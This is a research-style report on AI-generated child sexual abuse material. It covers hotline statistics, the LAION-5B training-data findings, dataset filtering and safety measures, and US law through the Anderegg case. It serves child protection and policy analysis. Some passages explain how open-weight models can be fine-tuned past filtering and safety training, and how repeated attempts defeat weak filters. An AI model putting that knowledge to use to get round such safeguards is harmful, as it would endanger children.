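# AI-generated child sexual abuse material: prevalence, training data and legal response

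## What the material is and what the counts measure

AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM) is sexual imagery of children that someone has made or altered with generative AI, software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text on request. "CSAM" alone covers all sexual abuse imagery of children, including ordinary photographs and film. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that assesses such material and works to get it removed, began monitoring AI CSAM in early 2023 and published its first report on it that October. The counts have risen since then. The main figures for 2025, 1.5 million in the United States and 8,029 in Britain, are both correct but count different things.

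The images fall into three kinds. A wholly synthetic image is a lifelike picture generated from a typed description, and it depicts no identifiable real child. An altered image begins as a real photograph or video, which may have been innocent or already abusive. For example, a pupil may put a classmate's holiday photo through a nudify service, an app or website that turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A likeness image is newly generated but resembles a particular child, such as a survivor whose abuse images have circulated online for years. In the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), the hotline's chief executive writes that staff can often tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know the scene never happened.

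Whether an image shows a real child does not settle whether the model was trained on images of real abuse. A model trained on photographs of real abuse can produce a picture of no particular person. A fake nude of a real pupil can come from a model that never processed an abuse image, because models can combine things they learned separately, as Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. The distinction also matters for the statistics, because the largest published number mostly concerns training data rather than generated pictures.

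Most of the still images come from image generators, models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures to produce new pictures from written requests. Some generators run only on their developer's servers, where the company can refuse requests and keep records. Others are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model on a private computer and change it. One way to change it is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of pictures that adapts the model to particular content. The IWF reports that offenders prefer models they can run privately because nobody moderates or logs their use.

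Hash matching is the standard way to find abuse images that are already known. A company compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from confirmed material, without an employee having to view the file. Because the method finds only copies, it misses a newly generated image until a hotline has seen the image and added it to the list. In the United States, online companies must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. CyberTipline figures reflect what companies and the public have reported, while IWF figures cover only material that trained analysts have viewed and judged criminal.

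### The IWF's figures

The IWF counts reports, images and videos, and news stories often confuse them. A report roughly corresponds to a webpage, which may hold one picture or many. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 491 reports with realistic AI CSAM in 2025 and 8,029 criminal images and videos from those reports. It also gives a two-year total of 15,036 images and videos, which leaves 7,007 for 2024.

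| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | 6,994 (by subtraction) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 (by subtraction) | 8,029 | – |

In 2025, reports of AI CSAM rose by 154% and videos more than 260-fold, while still images fell by about a third. Counting all items together, the rise was 14%, the figure given in the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The hotline's analysts suggest that people who had been making stills may have moved to video because several open video models came out that year, but they do not record this as data. The 400% surge that The Japan Times reported for the first half of 2025 refers to webpages, which went from 42 to 210 in a year.

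In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first six months of the year than in the whole of 2025. *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz*, from the Belgian broadcaster BRF, gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) adds that they cover only still images. The growth is fast, but it looks steeper because 2025 was a low year for stills. Annualized, the count for the first half of 2026 is about 2.8 times the 2025 total and 1.8 times the 2024 total.

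The figure of 4,512 images is 74 lower than the total in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, which is 4,586. Subtracting 3,443 videos from 8,029 items also gives 4,586. Revision after publication could explain the difference, though this is a guess. The hotline's video count also changed, from 3,440 in the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), published in January, to 3,443 by March. The discrepancy has little effect on the rise, which would be 38% instead of 40% if measured against 4,586.

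The IWF also counts AI images separately depending on how realistic they look. British law treats an AI image that passes for a photograph in the same way as a photograph. Cartoons, drawings and obvious computer graphics fall under a separate offence, and the 82 AI items of that type in 2025 are not included in the 8,029. In a 2024 survey of one dark web forum, analysts found that 90% of the AI images they assessed were realistic enough to count as photographic. That percentage applies only to the images they assessed on that forum.

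British sentencing guidelines sort CSAM into three grades of severity, with Category A the most severe. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos were Category A, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the hotline saw. The gap was narrower for still images, at 23% compared with 15%, although another IWF page gives the AI share as 33%, apparently over two years. The IWF concludes that people are using AI to make more violent content, and it may well be right, since a generator removes the practical limits on what an offender can depict. But the percentages describe only the material analysts found, and the AI share varied during the year. The Japan Times reported that 1,006 of 1,286 AI videos, or 78%, were Category A in the first half of 2025. The full-year totals imply a share of about 57% for the second half.

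Two features of the IWF's method affect its count regardless of how much material exists. First, the IWF searches proactively, and it acknowledges that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A single productive forum could change a yearly figure of this size. Second, analysts record an item as AI-made only when its source or metadata (the technical information attached to a file) indicates that it is, which lowers the count. They record everything else that looks like a photograph as a photograph, and this will include more AI-made material as generators improve.

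AI CSAM was a small part of what the hotline handled in 2025. The hotline acted on 449,298 criminal images that year, of which 4,586 (1%) were AI images. Staff confirmed 312,030 reports of all kinds, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and fewer than one in 600 of those contained realistic AI material.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

In the United States, NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 2025 figure and shows that few of those reports concern a generated picture.

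| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon's AI division, with no information anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users who engaged with or altered a CSAM file using AI, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to say what | 133,000+ |
| Users who tried to generate AI CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000+ |
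| CSAM that companies found in training data, Amazon's submissions aside | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

(The rows add up to about 1.43 million; NCMEC rounds its figures and gives most of them as minimums.)

The row with 7,000 reports, less than half a percent of the total, is closest to what most people imagine when they hear "AI-generated abuse images." Adding the attempts brings the count to 37,000. The 145,000 reports are harder to classify. Each involves a file that is itself CSAM, so they are all serious, but NCMEC's wording doesn't make clear whether the AI system produced a new image or received an existing one. All these figures count reports, not images, and one report can contain many files or none.

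Before this breakdown existed, a half-year figure had already been widely misunderstood. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first six months of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the error to the single "Generative AI" checkbox on the CyberTipline form. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking the box means that the reporter believes the file contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies also ticked it when they found old abuse photographs in training data, when a user typed a request that produced nothing, or when a user uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had interviewed NCMEC staff and companies about the reports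 in early 2025, and she suspected that Amazon's 380,000 reports were not reports of AI-generated images.

Amazon told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to a story that also ran in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Before training its models on data from outside sources, including the public web, Amazon had used software to match files against a list of known abuse images. At least 78% of the half-year total therefore did not involve AI-generated images. Amazon's reports are not a reliable count of real abuse photographs either. The company said it had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, "which yields a high percentage of false positives", but did not give the percentage. An unknown share of the 1.1 million reports for the full year presumably concerned harmless files.

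Fallon McNulty, who directs NCMEC's CyberTipline, said Amazon's reports contained almost nothing about where the material came from and that investigators could do nothing with them. Amazon replied that it does not have those details because of how it sources the data. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked even the file or its hash, that it had only just learned of the false positives, and that it had begun rebuilding the reporting system, which would take several years. A better reporting form will help only a limited amount, because companies largely decide what to put in it.

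Pfefferkorn was right to correct the half-year figure, but her conclusion that reports of AI CSAM are "very low-volume" looks too strong now that NCMEC has published its categories. Excluding Amazon's, there were about 330,000 reports for 2025, and more than 180,000 of those describe users generating, possessing, altering or trying to make content. She relied on McNulty's remark that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". That is hard to reconcile with 330,000 unless McNulty meant reports about training data, where the figure of 12,000 would fit better. Kale and colleagues, in a 2026 paper for a leading machine-learning conference, still wrongly describe more than 440,000 reports from that half-year as reports of AI-generated material.

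One company ticked the checkbox on a vast number of reports that involved no AI image, but the industry as a whole left it blank on most of the files that NCMEC staff judged to be AI-generated. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. Companies labelled just over 11,000, although the form has offered them the option since October 2023. The 158,000 figure is the best available measure of how much AI CSAM American platforms report to NCMEC. It relies on human judgement about pictures that are increasingly hard to tell from photographs, and it counts submitted files, so a picture that several companies reported may appear more than once.

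### What hotlines miss

Hotlines learn about material that someone finds and reports. The IWF acknowledges that it cannot see a substantial part of AI CSAM, which is on private devices and in encrypted exchanges. Pictures that teenagers make of each other may stay in a group chat and never reach a webpage an analyst could visit.

Report Remove, a service through which British under-18s can ask the IWF to block sexual images of themselves, gives a partial count of these cases. Since 2025 the form has let them indicate that they believe an image is fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports contained imagery over the legal threshold for CSAM. "Fake" here includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI, and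 the analysts rely on the child's word that an image is fake. The number of reports can also grow just because more children hear of the service. But unlike a hash match in a training set, each report comes from a particular child who had a reason to ask for help.

Surveys reach children who never report anything. A study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, the estimated rate was one in 25 children. The 1.2 million must be a projection from a sample to whole populations, so the rate is more informative. For the United States, Kale and colleagues cite a finding by Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools to detect CSAM, that one in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had been a victim of deepfake nudes.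 The two rates are of the same order of magnitude, which makes both slightly more credible, though the first covers a single year and the second has no stated period.

Other surveys asked victims of sexual extortion about the material used to blackmail them. Thorn found that 13% of American victims said the perpetrator had used AI to create it, while 41% of young Australian victims said someone had digitally manipulated it. "Digitally manipulated" is a wider term than "AI", which may explain part of the difference. Surveys about worry produce higher numbers still, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence of how often this abuse happens. In 2026 the UK Safer Internet Centre found that 60% of young people were worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate images of them.

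NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI CSAM who were identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. The count is far below the 1.2 million figure partly because the two cover different places and use different definitions, but probably mostly because cases seldom reach an investigator who can identify the child.

At a high school in Romania, a student used deepfake software to make fake nudes of 11 classmates, according to the IWF. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudify services, and 11 boys turned out to have made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, thousands of deepfakes spread through coordinated groups on a messaging app, affecting more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. In response, the government made it a crime to possess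 or view sexual deepfakes and raised the maximum sentence for making and sharing them to seven years.

### Which measure answers which question

"Prevalence" can mean the AI-made share of the abuse imagery in circulation, the number of people who make it, or the number of children it depicts, and no single source covers all three. The IWF's figure of 1% of images is the firmest measure of the AI-made share. Because of how analysts label what they see, it is better read as a minimum for the material the hotline handles than as an estimate for the internet. Large annual changes in the IWF's figures, such as the one for video in 2025, are good evidence of direction, but a 14% rise could come from a change in where the analysts searched.

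CyberTipline reports give some indication of how many people make or seek the material, but only on services whose operators look for it and report it. They provide almost no information about people who run open-weight models at home. The total also rises when a company improves its detection, so an increase in reports can be a sign of better safeguards.

Only surveys give even an approximate rate of children affected. Respondents may not know that an image of them exists or which software made it, and researchers cannot check through a survey whether the image would meet a legal definition of CSAM. Data from Report Remove give a rough idea of how much that last limitation matters. Among reports in which British children said an image was fake, analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 56% in 2025 and 64% in the first half of 2026.

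## Training data and attempts to stop models producing the material

Image generators learn from picture collections too large for anyone to look through. Researchers had suspected for some time that these collections included abuse images, but had only anecdotal evidence until December 2023. That month David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied harms on online platforms, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which gave a count for LAION-5B. LAION, a German nonprofit, had compiled this index of more than five billion pictures on the public web, and developers had used parts of it to train the popular Stable Diffusion image generators.

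Each entry in LAION-5B consists of a link to a picture, the picture's caption from the original webpage, and some technical data, including a score for how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. Developers download the pictures themselves from these links to train a model. LAION therefore distributed only links, not pictures, but anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures almost certainly had illegal images on their drives.

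### How the study counted images nobody on the team could view

American law barred Thiel's team from looking at the material, and he described their workaround in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). The team began with the entries that LAION's own software had scored as most likely to be explicit and submitted the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash-matching service that fetches each picture itself. Analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a hotline whose analysts may legally view such material, then confirmed or rejected each match.

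The team then used confirmed images to find more. LAION-5B describes each picture mathematically, which let the team search for the entries closest in content to a confirmed image and run those neighbours through PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 initial matches in one segment of the data led to 2,773 neighbours. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88. Only 43 of the 88 were different pictures, and some appeared as many as eight times.

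The team also used a Thorn classifier, which estimates whether a picture is CSAM, to look for images that no hotline had catalogued. Finally, they compared exact file fingerprints in LAION's data with a list from NCMEC, which they could do without downloading any images.

The study flagged 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). Press reports differ mostly because some use the first count and others the second. Fortune (2023) reported more than 3,200 and Hendrix more than 1,000, while the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentioned only "hundreds" of known images. The figure of 1,673 in heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* matches neither count, and the article doesn't explain it.

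In a third count, LAION (2024) compared its index with about 16 million fingerprints from the IWF and C3P, plus Thiel's list, and found 2,236 distinct links. LAION calls this a strict upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. Thiel called his own count a significant undercount and guessed that the real number was two to five times what he had found.

Thiel has the better argument about trained models. LAION's bound covers only material that hotlines had already catalogued, and LAION matched exact fingerprints, a method that misses any file that has been changed. About 30% of the links Thiel's team checked no longer worked, but the pictures may well have been online when developers downloaded them to train a model. Even so, the plausible range is thousands of images among more than five billion.

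### Withdrawal, reissue and the models left behind

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press, although Stanford had been working on them for months. LAION's filters had relied on keywords and an image classifier. Thiel said a child-safety organisation could have helped it remove every known abuse image while assembling the index.

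Cleaning the dataset was difficult because a published list of the deleted links would have served as a directory of abuse images. Thiel came to think that sites should stop offering the dataset. LAION instead deleted the suspect links along with tens of millions of harmless ones, so that comparing the old and new versions would not reveal which ones were suspect. LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 in two versions. One omits about 65 million entries that had both a very high explicitness score and suspicious keywords. The stricter version omits 176 million, including most adult sexual content.

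Cleaning LAION's index does not change models already trained on the old version. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work and called for the withdrawal of "tainted models". The day before LAION's announcement, the company Runway removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and described this as the planned retirement of unmaintained code. Thiel estimated that thousands of models had already been derived from that version, and removing the original does not affect them.

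Developers who find abuse images in their training data after training a model can retrain it from scratch, which is expensive. Cheaper "unlearning" methods try to erase a concept from the trained model, but Kale and colleagues point out that these methods offer only a probability, not a guarantee, that the concept is gone.

The study established that the index contained links to abuse images, and some of those images were very likely used in training. It could not measure their effect on the models, because that would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with the images and one without. Generating the output needed for the comparison would be a crime in the United States. The report said that the images did not necessarily have a drastic effect beyond a model's existing ability to combine sexual activity with children, but that they probably had some influence, and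 that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Stanford's press statement described the models more bluntly as "trained directly on CSAM". Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and that Runway had released the version at issue.

Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its index. He suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot inspect private training data. According to The Star, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they scan their training data. Google and OpenAI say they have reported suspected abuse images to NCMEC, while Anthropic says it has reported none from its training data.

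Amazon has since published a review of its 2025 reports. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 suspected items from its training data as CSAM. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports. The retractions remove nearly all of the largest row in NCMEC's figures for the year. Amazon also gave NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed images, although it had earlier said it lacked the data for an actionable report.

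Data collected for safety tools can also contain child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found more than 120 images of identified or known victims in NudeNet, a dataset of over 700,000 images that developers had used to train a nudity detector. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset.

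### Why removing abuse images is not enough

Even if a developer removed every abuse image from the training data, a model could still learn what children look like from family photographs and what sexual activity looks like from adult pornography, and combine the two. Before Thiel's study, researchers assumed that general image generators produced the material only in this way.

Kale and colleagues used harmless pictures to show that image generators can combine features that never appear together in their training data. They trained the generators on portraits of people with blonde hair and portraits of people in glasses, with no picture showing both. Once the training data passed a certain size, the generators produced blonde people in glasses. Hair colour and glasses are simple features, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model combines more complicated ones.

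Developers therefore have to consider removing either children or adult sexual content from their training data. An earlier team removed all people from its data, but the resulting model could not draw people, and few customers would want such a model. Filtering out adult content is difficult because "sexually explicit" is hard to define, and researchers found that later Stable Diffusion models trained on data filtered this way could still produce explicit pictures. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content.

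Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the recommendation to filter pictures of children out of training data. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 93.9% of the pictures with children in one dataset, and the best on a second dataset found 92.4%. In a hypothetical collection of one billion pictures, 100 million of which show a child, a detector that finds 94% of those would miss six million. The top-scoring detector also wrongly flagged 35% of the test pictures that had no child in them, so a developer using it would lose a great deal of innocent data.

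The researchers then trained image generators from scratch, some on the full datasets and some on filtered versions. They used images of children wearing glasses as a legal stand-in for AI CSAM, which also combine a child with a feature that changes the child's appearance. Human raters judged whether each output showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, puts the extra effort at up to about ten attempts. This is a weak obstacle because users can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With a hypothetical success rate of one in five, 11 attempts give a 91% chance. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence is adequate only if the total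 time to success is prohibitive, and give 20 years as an example of the standard a developer might set.

They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, and none to open-weight models. Anyone with a model's parameters can teach it a missing concept through fine-tuning, and this worked even when the filtering had been perfect.

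Filtering also weakened some of the models' harmless abilities. In response to prompts for a mother, the filtered models generated women who looked older, and on one of the two datasets they were worse at generating playgrounds. A more precise filter removed some of these side effects but introduced others.

The study tested only filtering, which a company running a closed model would normally combine with other safeguards. Its models were also smaller than commercial ones. The researchers expect larger datasets to make the stand-in easier to produce, because a filter that misses the same share of pictures of children would leave more of them in the data.

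### What companies have promised

The main industry commitments are the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn and All Tech Is Human published in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. The principles cover every stage of a model's life cycle. Kale and colleagues, several of whom work at Thorn, describe what companies report doing at each stage.

| Stage | What the principles ask for | What companies report doing |
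|---|---|---|
| Develop | Clean training data, stress tests and marks that identify generated pictures | Avoiding sites known to host CSAM, hash matching, and tests on stand-ins |
| Deploy | Controls on abusive requests and outputs, and responsible hosting of models | Automatic screening, channels for user reports, and referral of some users to help services |
| Maintain | Action against the spread of harmful models and services, and up-to-date defences | Removing flagged models, blocking known ones and taking down adverts for nudify services |

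The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published two voluntary guidance documents in 2024 that address child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI 600-1, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, recommends content filters against CSAM among many other measures. AI 100-4, a survey of techniques for dealing with synthetic content, discusses testing, matching against known material, and filtering training data, requests and outputs.

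Companies' progress reports mostly list activities. Amazon's report gives unusually full figures for its training-data scan, but none for how often its models receive or refuse abusive requests. It says the company is "not aware of any instances" of its models generating CSAM, but Amazon is not allowed to try to produce the material, so it would learn of a failure only if a user reported it or a filter caught it. Ana-Maria Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support the recommendations without disclosing which measures they have deployed or how well they work.

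### Filters, marks and hosting platforms

Screening is the most direct safeguard for a closed model. One classifier checks the user's request, another checks the picture before the user sees it, and the company can close the account and report the user. But an accurate classifier needs realistic examples, which most companies are not legally allowed to hold. There is also no public benchmark for comparing classifiers, so outsiders have little basis for judging a company's claims about its own.

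Provenance marks record where a picture came from. Some are invisible watermarks within the picture, while others are records attached to the file under a shared standard called C2PA. Amazon's own image models add both by default. These marks don't prevent anyone from making abuse material, but they mainly help investigators, who need to know whether a picture shows a real child in danger. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) adds that a watermark on an image from a seized device can help police show that the device's owner made the image rather than just downloading it.

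Research is divided on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning. If someone has used AI to change part of a real abuse photograph, a watermark that labels the whole file as AI-made could lead an investigator to overlook a real victim. Kale and colleagues want watermarks that show which part of a picture is generated.

Model-hosting platforms are one of the few places where anyone can intervene after a model is openly released. Most prohibit models built to produce AI CSAM, but enforcement varies, and they generally remove a model after a complaint instead of checking it beforehand. Some block uploads that match a list of known harmful models, though this catches only exact copies. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 add-ons on public hosting platforms for making non-consensual images of real people. That figure isn't specific to children, but the same method of adapting models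 is used for both purposes.

### Why open release weakens central safeguards

Screening on a company's servers doesn't apply when someone runs an open-weight model privately. Users can also tamper with the filters supplied with the model and reverse its safety training by training it further. According to Kale and colleagues, most abusive AI material, and most models adapted to make it, come from open models.

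Hobbyist communities also share fine-tuned models and small add-on files, mostly for lawful purposes, so thousands of people can use a model that one person has adapted. Developers can ask people to identify themselves and accept rules before downloading a model, but cannot enforce those rules afterwards. Public download counts and descriptions give regulators some idea of what is circulating, but Mai and colleagues warn that uploaders can easily falsify this information and that it disappears when files move to private channels.

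### The testing problem

Developers usually look for dangerous abilities in a model by trying to trigger them, which is called red teaming. Generating AI CSAM is illegal in the United States, even for this purpose. Kale and colleagues list law enforcement as the only group that may do it, but police often lack the money or expertise to assess models. NCMEC and other hotlines may hold abuse images but may not generate them. Some developers therefore test stand-ins for the material, as Creţu and colleagues did, and others avoid the subject.

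A stand-in is useful only to the extent that it resembles AI CSAM, and nobody outside law enforcement can check how close the resemblance is. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that AI CSAM is more complex than an image of a child wearing glasses, and that a model's ability to produce one may differ from its ability to produce the other. Poor results on a stand-in are cause for concern, but good results are much less reassuring.

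One remedy, a Stanford proposal described by Mithani (2025), is for Congress to let technology companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. No such US exemption exists yet. Britain passed a legal defence in 2026 for testing by organisations that the government approves, but it was not yet in operation as of November.

Suriyakumar et al. (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, propose assessing an adapted model without generating images, by inferring what it can do from its parameters or from its internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing an input. They designed the method for hosting platforms, which have too many uploads to test by hand and could not lawfully generate images to test whether a model can produce CSAM. Any such method is also difficult to check against real cases, because researchers who seek out models trained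 on CSAM may expose themselves to legal risk, as Kale and colleagues warn.

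## Whether images that show no real child can be punished

Generating AI CSAM can be a crime in the United States even when the purpose is to test a model, yet in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the government could not prosecute a man for possessing such images at home. The ruling in the case, *United States v. Anderegg*, depended on the fact that his images showed no real child. Altered images and likeness images have an identifiable victim, so the case for punishing people who make them is fairly simple. For wholly synthetic images, the argument against punishing possession goes like this:

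1. Nobody abuses a child to make a wholly synthetic image.
2. The government may ban private possession of an image only to prevent such abuse.
3. So the government may not ban private possession of wholly synthetic images.

The first premise is true of generating a picture, but less clearly true of the model, which may have been trained on photographs of real abuse. Nobody can tell by looking at a picture whether the model that generated it was trained on such photographs.

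The second premise is ambiguous. If "such abuse" means only the abuse involved in making that particular image, the conclusion follows, but the premise is hard to defend, because a government has just as much reason to prevent abuse that an image leads to. If it means child abuse in general, the conclusion follows only if banning synthetic images would not protect any real child. That is a factual question, and the evidence on it is limited.

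### The evidence on harm

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists seven harms. Some are well documented, and others are inferred from research on other material. Several don't apply to wholly synthetic images.

| Harm | State of the evidence | Does it apply to wholly synthetic images? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real children, including known survivors | Documented | No |
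| Grooming and sexual extortion | Documented for extortion; less systematic for grooming | Grooming yes, extortion mostly no |
| Normalisation of abuse | Inferred from people who use other CSAM | Yes |
| Escalation to other offences | Inferred, apart from some offenders' own statements | Yes |
| Teenagers making images of their peers | Documented | No |
| Extra work in identifying real victims | Reported by hotlines and police, but not measured | Yes |
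| Commercial sale | Sales documented; effect on demand for real abuse inferred | Yes |

Grooming and sale both require someone to show or send the image to another person, and a government can ban that without banning possession. The case for punishing a person who keeps a synthetic image at home therefore rests mainly on normalisation, escalation and the burden on investigators, which is the best supported of the three. Police who seize a realistic image may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist instead of helping a real one.

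The evidence for escalation is weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Insoll and others, which found that CSAM users who viewed the material more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. The study did not concern AI images, and the correlation could arise because people already inclined to abuse children also view more CSAM. The IWF has found forum users discussing AI images as a deliberate "gateway" to other CSAM, which is evidence of what some offenders intend but not of how often viewers of AI images move on to other material.

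In 2018, before the current generators existed, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri argued that synthetic images could reduce abuse. As Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise it, the pair suggest that such material may not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved, and that for some people an outlet without contact could prevent offences against real children. Some population studies offer support, such as Diamond and others (2011), which linked wider access to pornography, including CSAM, to lower rates of sexual offending. But many other things change in a country over the same years, so these studies can't isolate the effect of the images.

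Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the substitution argument. They point out that substitutes in drug treatment are given in measured doses under supervision, whereas people use AI CSAM privately and without limit, often in communities that encourage them. They leave open whether some carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI CSAM, could help certain people avoid offending. Nobody appears to have tested substitution directly with AI images. The judges in *Anderegg* reviewed the wider research and called the results inconclusive, in a footnote reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). They cited a 2012 review in which the US Sentencing Commission reported that most research suggested viewing child pornography does not cause sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. They also cited the commission's 2021 finding that 43.9% of possession offenders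 had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. That percentage covers only people who were caught and sentenced, and it doesn't show that the images came first.

Because the evidence is so uncertain, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place it on anyone who claims the material is harmless, whereas American free-speech law generally places it on the government.

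### Five Supreme Court cases

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity but may not punish someone merely for possessing it in private at home. Police had found obscene films in a man's home, and the Court rejected Georgia's argument that the state could protect his mind from their effects. In a footnote, the Court said there may be "compelling reasons" to ban possession of other material.

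*Miller v. California* (1973) set the obscenity test that courts still use. A work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way; and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover obscene works.

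In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that states may ban child pornography even when it is not obscene. Its main reasons were that producers abuse children to make it, that circulation prolongs the harm to those children, and that sales give producers a motive to make it. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possession at home as well. The Court reasoned that Ohio was trying to protect victims and destroy a market, rather than control people's thoughts.

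In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a 1996 ban on images that merely appear to show a minor, because *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on harm to real children and because the ban covered material that was not obscene. The government had argued that synthetic images would sustain the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer-generated images would suffice. The Court made this version of the substitution argument without data on what offenders buy.

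These cases left one combination undecided: an image that is obscene, shows no real child and never leaves the owner's home.

### Two federal statutes

Federal law deals with the material under two headings. The child pornography statutes cover images made using a real minor, and images created or altered so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A minor is identifiable if people could recognise the child as an actual person, for example by the face or a birthmark, and prosecutors need not prove the child's name. These provisions cover altered images and many likeness images, whether or not they are obscene. The definition also includes computer images "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor, but a defendant can generally answer such a charge by proving that no actual minor was involved.

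Wholly synthetic images therefore usually fall under the obscenity statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which Congress passed in 2003 in response to *Free Speech Coalition*. It covers any obscene depiction of a minor, including drawings, whether or not the minor exists. A jury decides whether an image is obscene.

In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn expects online companies to report computer-generated and photographic material alike and leave these constitutional distinctions to prosecutors and courts.

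### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, allegedly used Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta reported the messages to NCMEC in October 2023. Prosecutors charged him under § 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor under 16. The Justice Department said when it announced the charges in 2024 that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

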